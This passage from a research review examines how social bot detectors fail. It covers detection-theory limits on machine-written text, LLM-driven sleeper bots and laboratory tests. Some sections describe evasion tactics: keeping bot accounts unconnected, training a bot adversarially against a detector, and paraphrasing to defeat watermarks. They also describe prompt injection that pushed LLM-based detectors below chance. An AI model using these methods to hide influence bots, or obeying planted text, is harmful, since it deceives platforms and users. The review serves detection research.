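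Only 59% of the accounts above the threshold were bots, and Botometer found 20% of all the bots. For German politicians mixed with the self-declared bots, precision was 24% and recall was 10%. The overall figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.5%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 8% if 1% of accounts were bots instead of 15%.

Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians might really have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 whom it had wrongly flagged and found only one who had automated anything, by forwarding her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly been tweeting. The low recall is harder to interpret because it was measured on bots that announce themselves, which most people don't worry about. Still, a person reading the profiles would have recognised most of these bots at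 once.

The scores were also unstable over the three months, with 27% of the self-declared English-language bots above the threshold on some days and below it on others. The same was true of 7.4% of the German politicians but only 0.6% of the American ones, which fits the suspicion that Botometer's makers had added members of Congress to the training data by then. Any claim that a detector has decayed has to allow for this instability, because a tool could flag a fifth fewer of the same bots in June than in March even if their operators had changed nothing.

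### The 2017 bots in order of age

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* called one set of bots traditional and the other a new wave. The table below sorts them by the average year in which their accounts were created, a figure from Cresci and colleagues' 2017 paper. The last column shows how many of each group the *LOBO* classifier caught when it had seen no examples of them. (The descriptions of some groups in *LOBO* don't match its own table. The group sizes do, so the column follows those.)

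| Group | Label in 2017 | Average creation year | Suspended by Twitter | Caught unseen by *LOBO* classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao Yang's spammers | Traditional | 2009 | 8.6% | 2% |
| Job-offer bots, larger group | Traditional | 2009 | not checked | 2% |
| Amazon bots | Social | 2011 | 0.0% | not tested |
| Rome election bots | Social | 2012 | 4.6% | 49% |
| Bought fake followers | Simple | 2012 | 73.5% | 87% |
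| Job-offer bots, smaller group | Traditional | 2013 | not checked | not tested |
| Talnts bots | Social | 2014 | 3.8% | 1% |
| Scam-link bots | Traditional | 2014 | 99.0% | not tested |

Neither the labels nor the outcomes follow chronological order. The scam-link bots, the crudest in the collection and the most heavily suspended, were among the youngest. The Amazon bots were labeled part of the "new" wave, although their accounts were older than most of the others. A classifier from 2018 missed spammers from 2009 almost as completely as it missed the Talnts bots, because it had no examples of either. The old spammers were also harder to learn to detect. After 32 examples, the classifier caught 49% of them, compared with 95% of the Talnts bots.

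BotOrNot's results don't fit a sequence of generations either, since it missed most of the Rome bots but caught a reported 95% of the Amazon bots from the same wave. At least one figure in the 2017 table's row for the Amazon result is wrong, because accuracy (given as 0.922) can't be lower than both the share of bots caught (0.950) and the share of genuine accounts passed (0.981). But the high detection rate is probably real, because when Echeverría and colleagues queried a later version, it gave 94% of the surviving Amazon bots a score above 0.5.

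The later version also gave scores above 0.5 to 92% of the surviving Rome bots, which supposedly looked normal when any tool judged them one at a time. The most likely reason for the change is that Botometer's makers had since retrained it on such accounts. A tool that judges accounts individually could therefore recognise the Rome bots once they were known, even if discovering them had required comparing accounts as a group.

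Creation dates are limited evidence because operators buy aged accounts and an average hides the spread within a group. The dates also don't rule out that operators learn. But they do show that crude and careful bots were on Twitter at the same time, so moving from one group to the next in the 2017 tables does not mean moving forward in time. The generational reading persists in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), which credits the 2017 dataset with first showing that the previous generation of classifiers degraded sharply on social spambots.

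### Three reasons a detector can fail

A detector that scored high on one test may score low on another for at least three reasons. Operators may have learned what the detector looks for and changed their bots (adaptation). The new test may contain a kind of bot that the detector never learned about, whether or not anyone was trying to evade it (mismatch). Or the original score may have been too high because the detector had learned a quirk of its dataset (inflation).

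Adaptation, inflation and mismatch have probably all happened. Spammers who bought followers to get round Twitter's following limit were adapting to a rule. Inflation best explains the near-perfect scores on the 2017 data. Mismatch is enough to explain the result for the Rome bots, because Chao Yang's classifier had learned from accounts that spread links to malware and phishing sites, while the Rome accounts retweeted a politician. There is no published evidence that the marketing firm knew of the classifier.

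Bots take time to adapt, so a record of adaptation might show how long a new detector can be expected to last against sleeper bots run by language models. A record of dataset mismatch can't provide that estimate, because a detector may fail on the day these bots appear, even if no operator has studied it. The detector may then recover quickly if 32 examples are enough, but somebody first has to find those 32 among accounts that still behave like ordinary users.

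Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by freezing a detector and testing it on carefully chosen samples. The table shows, for each explanation, the results to expect if it alone were true.

| Test of the frozen detector | Adaptation | Mismatch | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample of the same kind of bot, same period | Works | Works | Fails |
| Different kind of bot, older than the detector | Works | Fails | Fails |
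| Same operators' bots, after they learn of the detector | Fails | Works | Fails |

Another useful check would be to keep the same bots but swap the human accounts. A detector that had learned to rely on mentions of earthquakes would then flag many of the new human accounts as bots.

Chao Yang and colleagues' trial on 3,500 fresh accounts resembles the test in the first row. Most of the accounts their classifier flagged were spammers or suspicious advertisers, a fairly good result that counts against pure inflation in their case. *LOBO* covers the second row, and the failure on spammers from 2009 can't be due to adaptation, because the classifier was built nine years later. Only the test in the third row would demonstrate an arms race, and none of these studies attempts it. It requires following the same operators for years, with access to their accounts before and after.

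That became much harder in 2023, when Twitter ended the free data access that researchers had depended on. Even before then, as Torusdağ and colleagues explain, Twitter's rules let researchers share only the ID numbers of accounts and tweets, so anyone repeating a study had to download the material again, and by then Twitter had often deleted the bots it had caught. When Echeverría and colleagues looked for the 100 scam-link bots again, only one was left. Retests of old datasets therefore overrepresent the bots that Twitter didn't catch.

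Without affordable access, outside researchers can no longer measure decay in the simplest way, which is to run an unchanged detector on a fresh random sample of accounts each year. Much new work reuses old datasets instead. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) aims to build a detector that keeps working when the dataset changes, and takes 14 of its 15 datasets from the public archive that Botometer's makers maintain. The other, from 2023, contains LLM-driven bots.

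## What theory says about the limits of detection

The datasets do not make clear how often operators have actually adapted to detectors. Mathematical models can show when adapting would benefit operators, and how much evidence any detector needs to identify a bot that writes almost like a person.

### Why a cycle arises

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows what the filter has learned and edits the next message to get past it.

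Their filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word (positive if it is more common in spam, negative if more common in genuine mail) and blocks a message if its total exceeds a threshold. The spammer's best reply is to find the cheapest edits that bring the total below the threshold, and to make them if they cost less than the message will earn. The message must still sell the product, which limits how much the spammer can change.

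Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. The filter missed 94 of the unedited spam messages. Once the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the filter missed all 481. They then built a filter that also checked whether an innocent-looking message was one a spammer would have produced by editing spam. That filter missed 93 and blocked no genuine mail.

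The filter recovered because it moved second, with exact information about the spammer's costs and methods, while the spammer still assumed it faced the old filter. When both sides kept adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. Words the spammer added in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they then began to count as innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. This spammer could only add words, so the result shows that such a cycle can continue indefinitely, not that it must.

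The model also assumes that each side knows everything about the other. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call this unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. They found efficient ways to reverse-engineer linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. Much therefore depends on whether the attacker can see the filter's verdicts. Botometer gave its scores to anyone who asked, so an operator could have adjusted a bot until its score fell. With a platform's private system, the operator mostly learns only that an account has been removed.

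Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe the cycle from the platform's side, in four phases:

- **Attack:** the attacker operates unnoticed.
- **Detect:** the platform has noticed but is still preparing a response.
- **Defense:** the response works, and the attacker hasn't yet realised.
- **Mutate:** the attacker knows and is looking for a way round.

Facebook tried to shorten the Attack and Detect phases and lengthen Defense and Mutate. It could prolong Defense by letting a suspected phisher keep seeing his own messages while hiding them from everyone else. It tried to prolong Mutate by favouring features that were hard to change. Phishers could easily reword a message, but once Facebook used features of their IP addresses, they had to route their attacks through botnets and proxy networks around the world. *Deep Entity Classification*, a later Facebook paper,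 still lists features that resist manipulation among the requirements for an effective defence.

Speed could matter more than accuracy. Stein and colleagues would rather respond to an attack today, when it affects 1,000 users, with a 2% false positive rate than tomorrow, when it affects 100,000, with a 1% rate. They chart one phishing attack that Facebook noticed in the eighth hour.

A sleeper bot can stretch the Attack phase to months. Stein and colleagues name two advantages that a platform has over attackers: feedback from users, such as spam reports and rejected friend requests, and an overview of what is normal across the network. Hardly anyone reports small talk, so a sleeper largely cancels the first advantage. But waiting also carries a risk for the operator. A fake account yields its value over its lifetime, so an operator who loses one in its eleventh month, before using it, has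 wasted that time.

### The limit for a single text

A platform can detect bots only if they differ from people in some way, no matter how fast the platform learns. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much their texts differ. It is the largest gap that any test could achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

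Recall can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1 and a platform accepts a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 11% of machine texts. If machines wrote 1% of all texts, humans would have written at least nine in ten of the flagged texts.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

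AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The proof plots recall against the false positive rate. Recall can't exceed 1 or the false positive rate plus TV, whichever is lower, and the formula gives the area under that limit, which is the highest possible AUROC. A TV of 0.1 limits AUROC to 0.595. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and catching 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% requires at least 0.89.

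The theorem holds for any two sources, including a model trained to imitate one person or group. But Sadasivan and colleagues' forecast that TV will shrink as models improve can be disputed. They found that TV fell with model size in small networks that learned artificial three-token sequences, and in four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose vocabulary they reduced to five symbols to make the calculation feasible. These results are weak evidence of how today's chatbots compare with people on social media, especially as chatbots' makers train them to be helpful and polite, which is not how most people post. However, an operator could train a model specifically to sound like ordinary users.

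*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that detection will work only until models come close enough to human text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) points out that "LLM-generated text" has no clear definition. Many people now have a model correct or translate what they write, which makes human posts more like machine posts and could lower TV even if bots stayed the same.

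Results on disguising text have become more mixed. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran machine text repeatedly through a paraphrasing program, a watermark detector's recall fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. (Watermarks are statistical patterns that a model's maker hides in its choice of words.) *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested one of the same paraphrasers on nine detectors and found that it raised AUROC for five of them, apparently because the paraphraser left detectable patterns of its own. Yet all nine caught fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold, and that measure matters more to a platform than AUROC.

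### The reply from many samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object that a detector need not judge one text at a time. Their example is a Twitter account, which supplies many posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between *n* machine posts and *n* human posts is roughly

1 − e^(−*nI*),

where *I* is positive whenever the two sources differ at all. As *n* grows, TV approaches 1 and the ceiling on AUROC rises with it. They put the number of posts needed at the order of

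(1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − AUROC)).

With a total variation distance of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.99, this comes to about 460 posts, up to a constant factor. Halving the distance quadruples the number of posts.

The number of posts needed can be much lower, because the square applies when a slight difference is spread over every post. A bot that wrote exactly like a person in nine posts out of ten and gave itself away in the tenth would also have a TV of 0.1. A sample of fifty of its posts would contain at least one giveaway more than 99% of the time.

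In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised AUROC from 73% to 97%. In theory, a second independent text should have raised it to only about 81% if the scores followed bell curves, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

Besides independence, the argument assumes that the best detector knows both sources exactly. A platform doesn't know which model an operator uses or what instructions the operator gave it. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) relaxes this assumption by treating machine text as a mixture from many models.

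### How many posts it takes

The evidence in a post can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the post is if a bot wrote it than if a person did. The natural logarithm of this ratio is measured in nats, and the nats from independent posts add up. Suppose that a bot's posts carry 0.05 nats each on average, so that a typical post favours "bot" over "person" by about 5%. If a platform tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 genuine accounts, it can wait until the combined ratio reaches 10,000, or 9.21 nats. On average this takes

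9.21 / 0.05 ≈ 184 posts.

An account that posts twice a day reaches that point in three months. The platform would wrongly flag about 99 of 990,000 genuine users, however long it monitored them.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, built a working test with this stopping rule. A program starts with one unit of money and bets, text by text, that the source is a machine. If the source is human, the program can't expect to gain money, so the chance that its total ever reaches 10,000 units is at most 1 in 10,000. A platform can therefore check after every post without adding to the risk of a false alarm. If a platform instead flagged each account at its first suspicious post, a detector that is right about 99% of human posts would wrongly flag 84% of people by their 184th post.

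Chen and Wang's test needed about 100 texts on average under ideal settings, and about 300 when it had to estimate the settings from the first few texts. They used news articles and allowed error rates of 0.5% to 10%, much higher than 1 in 10,000. The figure of 0.05 nats may therefore be optimistic for short posts.

The table shows how the number of posts changes with the evidence in each post. The second column uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits TV to at most the square root of half the average evidence in nats.

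| Evidence per post (nats) | Highest possible AUROC on one post | Posts needed from one account | Posts each from 100 accounts known to act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 18 | under 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 184 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 921 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0.52 | 9,210 | 92 |

The values in the last column are so low because a platform that already knows 100 accounts belong together has to reach 9.21 nats only once for the whole group. In practice, the platform faces two complications.

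### Lasting quirks and unknown groups

Posts from one account are not independent. In a second theorem, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of posts needed for detection rises with the strength of this dependence and with how many posts share a topic. They assume that different topics are independent, so more posts always help eventually.

Dependence can do more damage when it runs through the whole account. People have lasting quirks, and an LLM-driven bot can have them too if its operator gives it a persona. Suppose these quirks give the scores of any two posts from the same account a correlation of 0.05. Then *n* posts are worth only

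*n* / (1 + 0.05(*n* − 1))

independent ones, which never exceeds 20. At 0.05 nats each, even an endless history adds up to only 1 nat, far short of 9.21. The detector can be sure that the account is odd, but it can't tell an odd person from a bot.

Chen and Wang allow for this by flagging a source only if its average score differs from that of human texts by more than human writers differ from one another. The test therefore never flags a bot that stays within the normal human range. The allowance also increases the number of texts needed to detect other bots. If ordinary differences between writers are 80% as large as the difference between machine and human text, the main term in Chen and Wang's estimate of that number grows at least 25-fold.

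A large number of posts will therefore expose a bot that imitates human posts one at a time but doesn't add up to a believable person. If the bot's whole history could have come from a real user, the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved applies again, this time to whole histories, however long they are.

Pooling posts from many accounts can make detection possible when collecting more posts from one account would not. If 100 bots run on the same model, they have different personas but share the model's habits, so averaging over the accounts cancels the personas' quirks and leaves the habits. Even with the correlation of 0.05, two posts from each of 100 known accounts give about 9.5 nats, which is enough. This is a theoretical reason to expect group signals to outlast signals from single accounts.

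But a platform usually has to find the group first. One direct method is a scan test, which scores every possible group and keeps the highest total. The more groups a platform tries, the more likely one of them is to look suspicious by chance, so the threshold has to rise. In *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026), the threshold rises with the logarithm of the number of candidate groups. The number of ways to choose 100 accounts from 1,000,000 has a natural logarithm of about 1,018. Adding the original 9.21 brings the evidence required to 1,027 nats, which takes about 205 independent posts from each account instead of two.

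That is more than the 184 posts needed for one account, but it buys a stricter guarantee. Judging each account on 184 posts allows one false alarm per 10,000 people, whereas the group search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing any false alarm. Judging a million accounts one by one with an equally strict guarantee takes about 460 posts each, so pooling still helps, but by a factor of about two instead of a hundred. With lasting quirks, the blind search fails altogether, because it needs 1,027 nats and 100 accounts supply at most 1 nat each.

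A short list of candidate groups helps most. *On combinatorial testing problems* (2009) shows that whether a test can work depends crucially on the structure of the possible groups. If a platform considers only 1,000 groups, such as accounts registered in the same burst or behind the same set of IP addresses, the search adds just 6.9 nats. About three independent posts per account are then enough, or four with the quirks.

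Similarity between accounts can also supply the evidence needed to find the bots. A group of 100 accounts contains 4,950 pairs, so the required 1,027 nats works out to about 0.21 nats of suspicious similarity per pair. For 1,000 bots among the same million accounts, the requirement falls to about 0.016 nats per pair. *Detection and Recovery of Hidden Submatrices* (2023) shows for a related problem that the signal needed per pair also shrinks as the hidden group grows. Large botnets of similar accounts are therefore much easier to find than small ones, at least in principle. No computer could check every possible group of 100, so practical methods take shortcuts and may need a stronger signal.

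### What this means for sleepers

Before a sleeper bot activates, a platform may have evidence that the account is automated but none of its purpose. Suppose two people give the same model the same instructions, one to run a harmless experiment and the other to prepare for an election. Their accounts post the same kinds of things until the election, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0. No detector can then do better than guessing which account is malicious. Collecting more posts doesn't help, because more samples improve detection only when the accounts differ in some way.

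The preparations can still reveal the operator's purpose, for example through whom the accounts follow or how many register at once. If they don't, the platform has to act on automation alone. It would then also remove the harmless experiment and risk removing people who just use a model to write or translate their posts.

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* attributes the traces that botnets leave to a single controller and shared goals, and recommends measuring coordination instead of classifying individual accounts. A sleeping network already has a controller, but its shared goal becomes visible only when the accounts activate and start pushing the same message. Platforms can then limit their search to accounts that push the message, which leaves far fewer to examine. Those accounts also include activists who push it sincerely, so platforms need further evidence to identify the bots.

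The platform can then review what the suspected accounts posted while they were dormant. If the model's writing habits are even slightly detectable, months of small talk from a hundred accounts contain far more evidence than the two posts per account that the calculation requires. Pooling the histories that protected the accounts individually could therefore expose the group. This may happen too late if the bots' message is meant to influence a vote the next morning.

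### Staying hidden and having an effect

*Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) describes a tradeoff for bot operators, in which a more active bot can have more impact but is also easier to detect. An intermediate level of activity is therefore probably best for the operator. If defenders can work out that level, they may be able to look for it.

Software can search for the balance itself. *Socialbots on Fire*, a simulation study from 2021, trained one program to avoid detection and another to choose which users to connect with. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which a learning program ran each of four campaigns. Each campaign started with five active accounts and kept fifteen in reserve to replace those it lost. The program was rewarded for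 gaining followers and shifting their views, and penalised when the platform suspended its bots, so it could also learn from suspensions what to avoid.

As a rough illustration, suppose that each post pushing the operator's message carries 0.5 nats of evidence, ten times as much as small talk, and that posts are independent. One account can push the message about 18 times before it reaches the evidence threshold of 9.21 nats, or only about eight times if it has already made 100 small-talk posts at 0.05 nats each. A hundred fresh accounts that nobody can connect could push it about 1,800 times in all, but if the platform knows that they belong together, they can push it only about 18 times in total. The operator therefore gains far more by keeping the accounts unconnected than by making any one of them more convincing.

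In this calculation, small talk never makes an account less suspicious, because the detector already accounts for bots that make small talk. It did help early Twitter spammers, who mixed famous quotations in with their scam links. It would also help against any filter that treats ordinary posts as evidence that an account is genuine, the way Dalvi and colleagues' first filter treated ordinary words.

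The hardest case to detect is a single system that gives every account its own voice and schedule. If it draws these independently for each account from the range found among real users, methods such as digital DNA have no long shared sequence to find. But if the system made sure that no two bots ever posted at the same time or on the same subject, its accounts would overlap less than strangers do, which a group detector could notice.

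Even a perfect system of this kind has to deliver its message, and how much that reveals depends on the effect the operator wants. Pushing a slogan onto a trending list requires many accounts to post at once, as the Turkish bots did. Bots that slowly persuade people in conversation can spread their arguments over months and word each one differently. In the limit, no analysis of their posts can distinguish them from unconnected people who happen to share an opinion. A platform would then have to rely on evidence that the LLM doesn't produce, such as how the accounts were registered and which devices and connections they use.

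## Laboratory tests of detectors and people against LLM-driven bots

The number of posts a detector needs depends on how much a bot's posts differ from a person's. Researchers can only assume the size of that difference in theoretical work, but they can measure it in laboratory tests, where they know which accounts are bots. However, most laboratory bots have run for only minutes or days, or only inside a simulation, and none of those described below spent months posing as an ordinary user before pushing a message.

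### How well people recognise the bots

In March and April 2024, in the demonstrations behind the term "sleeper social bot", Doshi and colleagues put college students on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. The students typically spent 20 minutes there with five bots and five members of the research team, discussing a fictional California ballot measure to ban under-13s from social media. The bots ran on GPT-4 Turbo, each with a persona of about 100 words. They opposed the measure by repeating five falsehoods about it in varied wording, while the team members posted only true statements in its favour.

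The students didn't realise that bots were present, and those who tried to pick them out afterwards were mostly wrong. Doshi and colleagues call the sample small and give neither the number of students nor the number of guesses. Random guesses among the five bots and five team members would be wrong half the time, so a handful of wrong guesses proves very little. The team members also stuck to one side of one topic, so the bots stood out less for doing the same. The bots' makers read the posts back in full and found them "a bit robotic" because the bots kept returning to the measure. The demonstration shows only that GPT-4 Turbo could get through a short conversation with people who weren't looking for bots.

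La Gatta and colleagues analyse a longer and larger test that used the bots whose learning program tried to avoid suspension. The test concerns how bots behave rather than how they write. The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 86 of them took an active part over five days on a mock social network with 80 bots. Each day the participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots, and they earned a bonus for accurate reports.

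Together, the participants reported 42 of the 80 bots at least once. They also reported 35 of the 225 human accounts, a false positive rate of about 16%. The rate among people who posted was probably higher, since most of the 225 were hardly active. An account reported twice was more likely to be a bot (63%) than an account reported once (47%). The participants filed only five reports on the first day, all of them wrong. They did not measurably improve from the second day on, though nobody told them whether their reports were correct.

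Detectors trained on older datasets did no better, with accuracy between 39% and 56%, compared with 58% for trusting every human report. Bots made up 26% of all accounts, but this comparison must have used a smaller set that was about half bots, because a detector that flagged every account had a precision of 51%. After retraining on accounts from the experiment, two of the detectors reached F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.75, up from 0.56 and 0.48. This improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because flagging every account would have scored 0.68. La Gatta and colleagues got their best results by combining human reports with detectors.

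### Existing detectors against simulated Reddit bots

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) built BotSim-24, a dataset of 1,907 real users and 1,000 simulated bots, around six news forums on Reddit. The bots ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They were meant to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and to hide this by joining discussions of other international news. Of the bots in these studies, they come closest to having a cover life. The researchers also gave them activity figures like those of real users.

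Qiao and colleagues then trained eleven detectors on part of the dataset and tested them on the rest. Because the training data included examples of these bots, a low score means that the signals were weak, not that the data were out of date. The table compares some of the results with those on TwiBot-20, an older Twitter dataset.

| What the detector uses | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
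|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity figures (best of four) | 86% | 78% |
| Text only | 71% | 51% |
| Text and profile | 85% | 68% |
| Network of interactions (GCN) | 77% | 73% |
| Network of interactions (BotRGCN) | 87% | 90% |

Labeling every account in BotSim-24 as human would be correct 66% of the time. The text-only detector was much less accurate than that, and the detector that combined text with profile data was only slightly more accurate.

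The last two rows are graph detectors, which classify an account partly by the accounts it interacts with. BotRGCN did better on the LLM-driven bots than on the old ones, but Qiao and colleagues attribute this partly to a flaw in their simulation. They had collected the real users' posts beforehand, so bots could reply to people but no person ever replied to a bot. A graph detector could learn that pattern instead of how bots behave. The two best graph detectors did worse when the researchers reversed the direction of randomly chosen links, and worst when about half the links were reversed. People would presumably reply to a chatty bot on a real platform, so the 90% is probably too high. The shortcut came from how the researchers had obtained the human accounts, as with the earthquake tweets in the 2017 data.

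*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), a later simulation, gave its bots more realistic network ties. It reports that graph detectors mostly had F1 scores of 60% to 70% on these bots, compared with 85% to 95% on traditional datasets. Accuracy fell to 61.9% even when the bots ran on a very small model. The paper compares this with 72.7% for BotSim, but that figure matches the weakest of Qiao and colleagues' graph detectors. The comparison therefore overstates how much harder the new bots are to find, although one would expect lower accuracy once bots' links no longer reveal them.

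### A detector built for LLM-driven accounts

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed specifically for LLM-driven bots. It uses an account's profile, its sequence of posts, replies and retweets, and scores from two programs that estimate whether a machine wrote each tweet. The detector was 97.5% accurate on BotSim-24 and 98.5% accurate on Fox8-23, which contains 1,140 bots from a real LLM-driven network and 1,140 people.

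These are the best results in this literature, and they seem to contradict the pessimistic results from BotSim-24. But Wang and colleagues also ran the detector with some of its data removed.

| Data used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Machine-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

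The profile alone did as well as everything together, or better. So the detector's success owes little to recognising machine-written posts.

It may be partly due to the datasets instead. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from four older collections, whose names suggest they date from 2019 or earlier, and the profile data include each account's creation date. A detector could exploit the difference in age between these accounts and the bots, as detectors could in the Texas A&M honeypot data. In BotSim-24, a language model invented the bots' usernames and self-descriptions, and TRACE-Bot uses a language model to read profile text. Qiao and colleagues' profile-based detectors used only numerical data, which may be why they did so much worse. An operator could change a self-description in seconds, so profile text would be a fragile signal.

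There are other reasons to be cautious about Wang and colleagues' results. BotRGCN scored between 57% and 69% in their test, depending on the variant, compared with 90% in Qiao and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues also list BotSim-24 as 1,000 people and 1,906 bots, nearly the reverse of the original counts. If they swapped the labels, the accuracy figures would be unaffected, but the recall they report for bots would be recall for people. Their robustness tests varied the amount of training data and the ratio of bots to people, but did not include bots that had changed in response to the detector.

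More encouragingly for defenders, TRACE-Bot still had an F1 score of 0.90 on Fox8-23 with a tenth of the labelled training accounts. Once somebody has identified a modest number of a network's bots, finding the rest may be fairly easy, as it was when Echeverría and colleagues added 32 Talnts bots to their training data.

### What short posts give away

The last row of the table is the most direct measurement here of how well software can recognise machine-written short posts, though it measures detection per account rather than per post. Wang and colleagues summarised the scores of each account's tweets, for example by their average and maximum. On Fox8-23, the detector caught 90% of the bots, but the published precision implies that it also wrongly flagged about 25% of people. On BotSim-24, it missed about 20% of bots and wrongly flagged about 20% of people.

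Those error rates are high given that Fox8-23 has an average of 191 tweets per person and 131 per bot. In the earlier calculation, which assumed 0.05 nats per post, a similar number of posts kept false alarms to one person in 10,000, but the real detectors wrongly flagged one in four. The gap may be due partly to the detectors, which nobody had tuned to these bots or to tweets, and partly to people's lasting quirks, which more posts would not average out.

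General-purpose language models have not done better at spotting bots from text. Qiao and colleagues had several of them classify BotSim-24 accounts from their posts alone. GPT-4 Turbo was right 39% of the time without examples and 71% with five. Llama 3, a smaller open model from Meta, improved only from 55% to 58%.

Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, had language models rewrite the tweets of known bots, then asked three models whether an account's tweets were original or rewritten. Llama did best. Averaged over three ways of asking, it was right about 70% of the time on rewritten tweets and 67% of the time on untouched ones, so it seems to have wrongly called a third of untouched accounts rewritten. These are older models, and a specialised detector could do better, but none of these tests showed a false positive rate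 nearly low enough for a platform to suspend people based on their writing.

### Attacks on detectors that use language models

Orenstein and Birman mainly studied detectors that are themselves language models. The detectors read an account's profile and all its tweets and answered "human" or "bot". They were tested on 2,000 accounts from TwiBot-20, half of them bots. Without any attack, Llama was 91% accurate and Gemma, an open model from Google, was 89% accurate. A third model, Mistral, labelled almost every account human, which made it useless for the task.

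Rewriting the bots' tweets lowered Llama's average accuracy to between 81% and 89%, depending on the method, and Gemma's to between 57% and 64%. Llama may have remained fairly accurate because its input still included the profile, with the verified status that is enough to classify most accounts in TwiBot-20.

Text planted in an account to manipulate the detector did more damage, reducing average accuracy to 49% for Llama and 47% for Gemma, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The reported 48% reduction is relative, since Gemma lost about 43 percentage points, or 48% of its original accuracy. Older detectors that compare follower counts or posting times don't have this weakness because they don't take instructions. Defenders who adopt language models as a new way to read accounts therefore also give operators a new way to interfere with detection.

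Orenstein and Birman's defence, LSABRE, uses several models to check whether an account looks manipulated. If they flag it, the system adds warnings to the instructions before the final classification. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, accuracy was 90% before the attacks, 73% under attack without LSABRE and 86% with it. Orenstein and Birman chose the parts of LSABRE based on which defences had worked best against these attacks, and they did not test the finished system against attacks adapted to it. Accuracy would probably fall below 86% if attackers could adapt.

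When the researchers repeated their tests about six months later, without any attack, Llama's accuracy had dropped from 91% to 85% and Gemma's from 89% to 79%. They suspect that updates to the models caused this. Like the shifts in Botometer's scores, these drops aren't evidence of evasion, because the accounts were the same.

Most of these accuracies come from test sets that were about half bots. The table shows what the same error rates would mean if 1% of accounts were bots.

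| Test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1% are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports (La Gatta and colleagues) | 53% | 16% | 3% |
| Machine-text scores, Fox8-23 (Wang and colleagues) | 90% | 25% | 3% |
| LSABRE under attack (Orenstein and Birman) | 86% | 13% | 6% |
| TRACE-Bot, Fox8-23 (Wang and colleagues) | 99% | 1.8% | 36% |

Orenstein and Birman describe their false positive rate of 13% as low and suitable for industrial use. On a platform with a million human users, it would wrongly flag about 130,000 of them. A platform could use such a detector to choose which accounts to examine further, but not to suspend accounts automatically. TRACE-Bot's lower rate is based on only four mistakes among 228 people.

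### Training a bot and a detector against each other

*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to running the detect-then-evade cycle in a laboratory. The researchers' bot, EvoBot, used Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They first trained it on tweets by real people in 12 Twitter communities. In each of four further rounds, they used the detector's results to train the bot, then retrained the detector on the bot's new output.

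The detector's F1 score against the bot from the same round fell from 0.85 to 0.79, 0.65, 0.56 and finally 0.55. The bot improved faster than the detector for three rounds, and then the score barely changed.

The original detector, left unchanged, scored 0.85 against the first bot and 0.39 against the last. The retrained detector scored 0.55, so retraining recovered about a third of the loss. The historical record lacks a test like this, in which a known opponent learns about a detector and the detector then fails. The result is good evidence that a bot can reduce a detector's performance by adapting to it, at least when the bot can get a verdict on everything it writes.

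However, the original detector was unusually easy to evade. It scored only 0.42 on the bots already in the dataset, so four rounds of training took EvoBot from much more conspicuous than those bots to slightly less conspicuous. Poor labels may explain part of that low score, since Qiao and colleagues consider the labelling of this dataset, TwiBot-22, unreliable. EvoBot also changed only the accounts' tweets, not their profiles or network links.

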